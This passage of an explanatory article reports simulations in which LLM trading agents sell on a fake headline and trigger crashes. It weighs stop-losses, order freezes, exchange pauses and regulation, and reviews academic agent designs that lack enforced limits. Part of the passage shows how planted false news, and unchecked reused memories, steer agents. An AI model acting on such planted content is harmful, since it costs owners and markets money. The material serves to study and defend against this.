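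Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent threshold. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales triggered still more. Without a stop-loss, the agents' orders arrive over four minutes, but stop-loss orders don't wait for an agent's next decision, so many can arrive almost together. If all 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares in one second, the price would fall by 120,000 × $0.0004, or $48, under the simulation's price rule, even at the price impact of a calm market.

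The 450 runs seem to be 50 repetitions of each combination of three models and three shocks. The 50 runs without a collapse are probably those in which Luna's agents faced the sell program. Those agents ignore falling prices, and the program alone was too small to trigger the stop-loss orders.

Prices in a real market may not fall as far as they do in the simulation. All the simulated agents have the same threshold, whereas real customers buy at different prices and choose different limits, so their sales are more spread out. Owners can also use a stop-limit order, which won't execute below a chosen price. These orders would limit the fall, but the owner might be unable to sell.

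Halting can also lose the owner money, because the owner keeps shares that may go on falling. Wang and Saxena conclude that halting doesn't trap investors in a falling stock. In the test where the share's true value fell by 8 percent, agents without controls caused a further drop of about 10 percent. The hard limits and order freeze prevented that drop, and the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value. However, the value in this test fell once and then stayed constant. If a company is failing, the value of its shares might keep falling for days, and a halted agent would hold them throughout unless its owner stepped in.

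### Freezing orders without asking the model

An order freeze responds only to the price. The simulated version starts when a 60-second price drop exceeds three standard deviations of the normal one-minute change. It doesn't call a language model, so it doesn't have to wait several minutes for an answer. It also blocks orders from agents that have already decided to sell.

The freeze alone reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6 to 1.1 percent with each of the three models. It also removed the agents' effect on the two price shocks. Together, the freeze and the hard limits prevented every crash that agents had caused or deepened in the main tests, even when source corroboration failed for half of the agents. When Wang and Saxena repeated the tests in 15 versions of the market, the largest falls stayed within 1.1 percentage points of those in a market without agents.

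The freeze works so well partly because it is very sensitive. Random noise moves the simulated price by about one cent per second, which gives a standard deviation of at most 7.7 cents over a minute (√60 × 1 cent), so three standard deviations are at most about 23 cents. An agent selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market, so two such orders close together can start a freeze.

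This sensitivity also causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so Gemini's agents were unable to trade for an average of about 24 minutes per calm hour. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the averages dropped to 0.2 and 1.5 freezes, and the freeze and hard limits still kept every fall within 1.5 points of the level without agents.

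A real share would probably produce more false alarms. If its one-minute price changes followed a bell curve, a fall of more than three standard deviations would happen by chance about once every two trading days (390 minutes × 0.00135 = 0.53 a day). Large moves are more common in real prices than under a bell curve, and many reflect true news.

A ten-minute freeze may also be too short. In the United Airlines case, a freeze that began with the steep fall at 10:57 would have ended at 11:07, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the company's denial. Agents that still had the false story in their feeds could then have started selling again. A freeze that lasted until a person had checked the news would avoid this, but owners would have to wait longer to sell after true bad news.

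Every agent in these tests has the freeze. In a real market, if only one owner installed it, that owner's agent would stop trading while other people's agents sold. Brokers may be better placed to run it, since they see prices and positions and can stop all their customers' agents at once.

### When exchanges pause trading

US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down after the crash of May 2010. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside that band. For shares above $3, the band normally extends 5 percent in each direction for large companies and 10 percent for most others. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

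Wang and Saxena simulated the 5 percent version. After the fake headline, it didn't start a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. Nor did it start one in any of 1,500 runs with the four real hoaxes. The reason is that the average falls along with the price. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is then

(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) / 5 = $96.80

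and the lower edge of the band is 5 percent below that, at $91.96. The price has lost 8 percent without touching the band. If it had fallen as far in ten seconds, the average would still have been almost $100, and the band would have stopped it at about $95.

Under the actual rule, exchanges update the average only when it has moved by at least 1 percent, so the band lags a little more than in this example and a pause is slightly more likely. But the simulated share resembles a thinly traded one, which would probably have the 10 percent band. With that band, the actual rule would be even less likely to stop the simulated crash.

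Limit Up-Limit Down does work against faster or larger falls. In the outside crash, it paused trading twice per run and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent. The rule did not exist when Emulex and United shares fell much further within minutes, but it would very likely have paused trading in both.

A separate rule stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The Associated Press hoax moved the index by about 1 percent, so this rule wouldn't have applied. A lower threshold would catch more hoaxes but would also interrupt trading on many ordinary days.

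A pause stops buyers who know that a report is false as well as sellers who believe it. If the report is true, the pause only delays the fall to the new value. Pauses help mainly by giving new buyers time to arrive, which may be why prices stabilised after the five-second pause in May 2010.

### Controls missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents, published or posted between January 2023 and March 2026, to find out whether builders already include such controls. They rated each design on four abilities (foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering afterwards) and on several kinds of security. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings for the four abilities, and full credit in none.

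No paper describes a way to stop trading that works without a language model. None records where a news item came from and also requires a second source. Seven designs take in news or similar material without any of the source controls that Wang and Saxena looked for. Six others received partial credit because they combine information through votes, debates or similar steps, and two more because they use selected or simulated inputs.

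None of the seven designs with published code enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a loss limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, the stop-loss is only a number that the model writes in its report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy that the program never uses. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither.

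The code also has weaknesses that could make a false report more damaging. Four of the seven programs store memories on disk and later reuse them without checking their contents, so a false claim could affect decisions long after the headline has gone. Two programs run model-written code on the owner's computer without isolating it.

These gaps don't show that agents now trading real money lack limits. None of the seven programs can send an order to a broker, so anyone who wants to trade with one must add that function and could add limits at the same time. The broker may also impose its own. But a builder who copies a popular design may wrongly assume that the code includes the protections described in the paper.

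The finer ratings are less certain than the finding that controls are missing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the code in three runs, which agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. However, it had already seen the human reviewers' ratings of the papers, which may have biased its labels towards theirs. A separate program searched the code for risk limits and order functions. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the papers, it disagreed with the human reviewers on 53 percent of judgments.

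### Rules in force and ideas under study

Ordinary trading programs already face some of the requirements that the academic designs leave out. Wang and Saxena cite rules in the US and the EU. The table separates these rules from measures that officials have only announced or discussed.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | In force in the US | Brokers with market access must block orders above preset credit or capital limits |
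| RTS 6 | In force in the EU | Algorithmic traders must check orders before sending them and be able to cancel all unexecuted ones |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | In force in the US | Exchanges pause trading in one share after a sharp move |
| Reports of serious AI failures and near misses | Announced in the UK | Extends existing rules on reporting major incidents |
| Framework for agents in finance | Planned in the UK | Would cover an agent's identity, authority and accountability |
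| Market-wide stop for faulty AI | Under study in the UK | Would limit or halt trading if AI models caused a crash |

The rules on orders mainly protect against one firm or customer trading too much. They would catch an agent that tried to sell 300,000 shares instead of 300. They aren't designed to catch 400 customers each selling $30,000 of the same share, because each order can be within its limit.

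The idea of a market-wide stop comes from Breeden's June 2026 speech. She suggested using simulations to explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, and whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives. She considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does, and thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed".

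Press reports made this sound more definite. Seers wrote in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that Breeden had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. The speech marks a change of emphasis, but it proposes no rule and sets no date for one.

MPs on the Treasury Committee had pressed the Bank of England to do more. In January 2026 they complained of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected this description in a letter published in April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running simulations and scenario analysis, focusing on herding.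 In its response to the committee, the Bank wrote that risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms use more advanced AI. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

Part of that work is Project Logos, the simulated market in which the BIS also plans to explore interventions that might change how agents behave. This could allow people to test controls they didn't design, unlike in the experiments by Wang and Saxena.

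Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, has also become more vocal about the risks. In evidence to Parliament in October 2025, reported by Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he said that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk for the time being, though he named herding as a possible one. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would normally speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. On 11 November 2026 he gave a speech about autonomous trading agents, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as *Principals and Agents*. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, he warned that these agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This warning is compatible with his earlier assessment that there was no systemic risk, which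 applied only to the present.

Later that month, the whole committee considered what happens when several agents respond to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee warned that autonomous systems could worsen volatility and liquidity pressures as their use grows. The government had asked the committee in October to consider the risks of agents, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

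In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins. Wang and Saxena report that the letter contained 13 questions, on topics including "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokers. The letter has no legal force, but it concerns agents that already trade for individual customers, whereas much of the British discussion concerns financial firms.

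### The case for relying on existing rules

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms and markets, is relying on its existing powers over AI and isn't asking for new ones. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of those powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA requires firms to know who is accountable for an AI system and holds senior managers personally responsible for it.

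There are good arguments for this position. Spreading false news to profit from a price change is already illegal, whoever or whatever reads it, and Mark Jakob went to prison for it long before LLM agents existed. Limits on orders apply whether a person or a language model made the decision. A rule written for today's agents could be out of date within a year. The evidence that agents can cause a crash comes from simulations. A badly designed market-wide stop could interrupt trading because of a false alarm.

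A survey by the Bank and the FCA in October 2026 gives this case some support. Legal 500 reports that 80 percent of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The sample isn't representative of the industry, and the survey doesn't cover private investors who connect their own agents to a broker.

Existing rules are weakest when no single participant does anything wrong. In the simulated crash, each agent sells an ordinary amount of shares that its owner holds, after reading news it was told to consider. Punishing the hoaxer afterwards doesn't give the sellers their shares back, and the hoaxer may be out of reach, as the members of the Syrian Electronic Army were for years. Rathi acknowledged a different gap, which is that AI tools giving general information instead of personal recommendations are outside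 financial regulation. He thought Parliament might eventually have to reconsider that boundary.

Firms may also be slow to adopt controls that no rule specifically requires. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The figure covers banks' use of AI in general, so it doesn't measure how many brokers could stop a large group of trading agents.

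Supervisors could learn more about agents' holdings without first deciding on new limits. Brokers know which customers have connected an agent and which shares those customers hold, and some also know which model each agent uses. If brokers reported this information for each share, a regulator could see, before any false headline appeared, whether several hundred customers with similar agents together held a large part of one thinly traded company.
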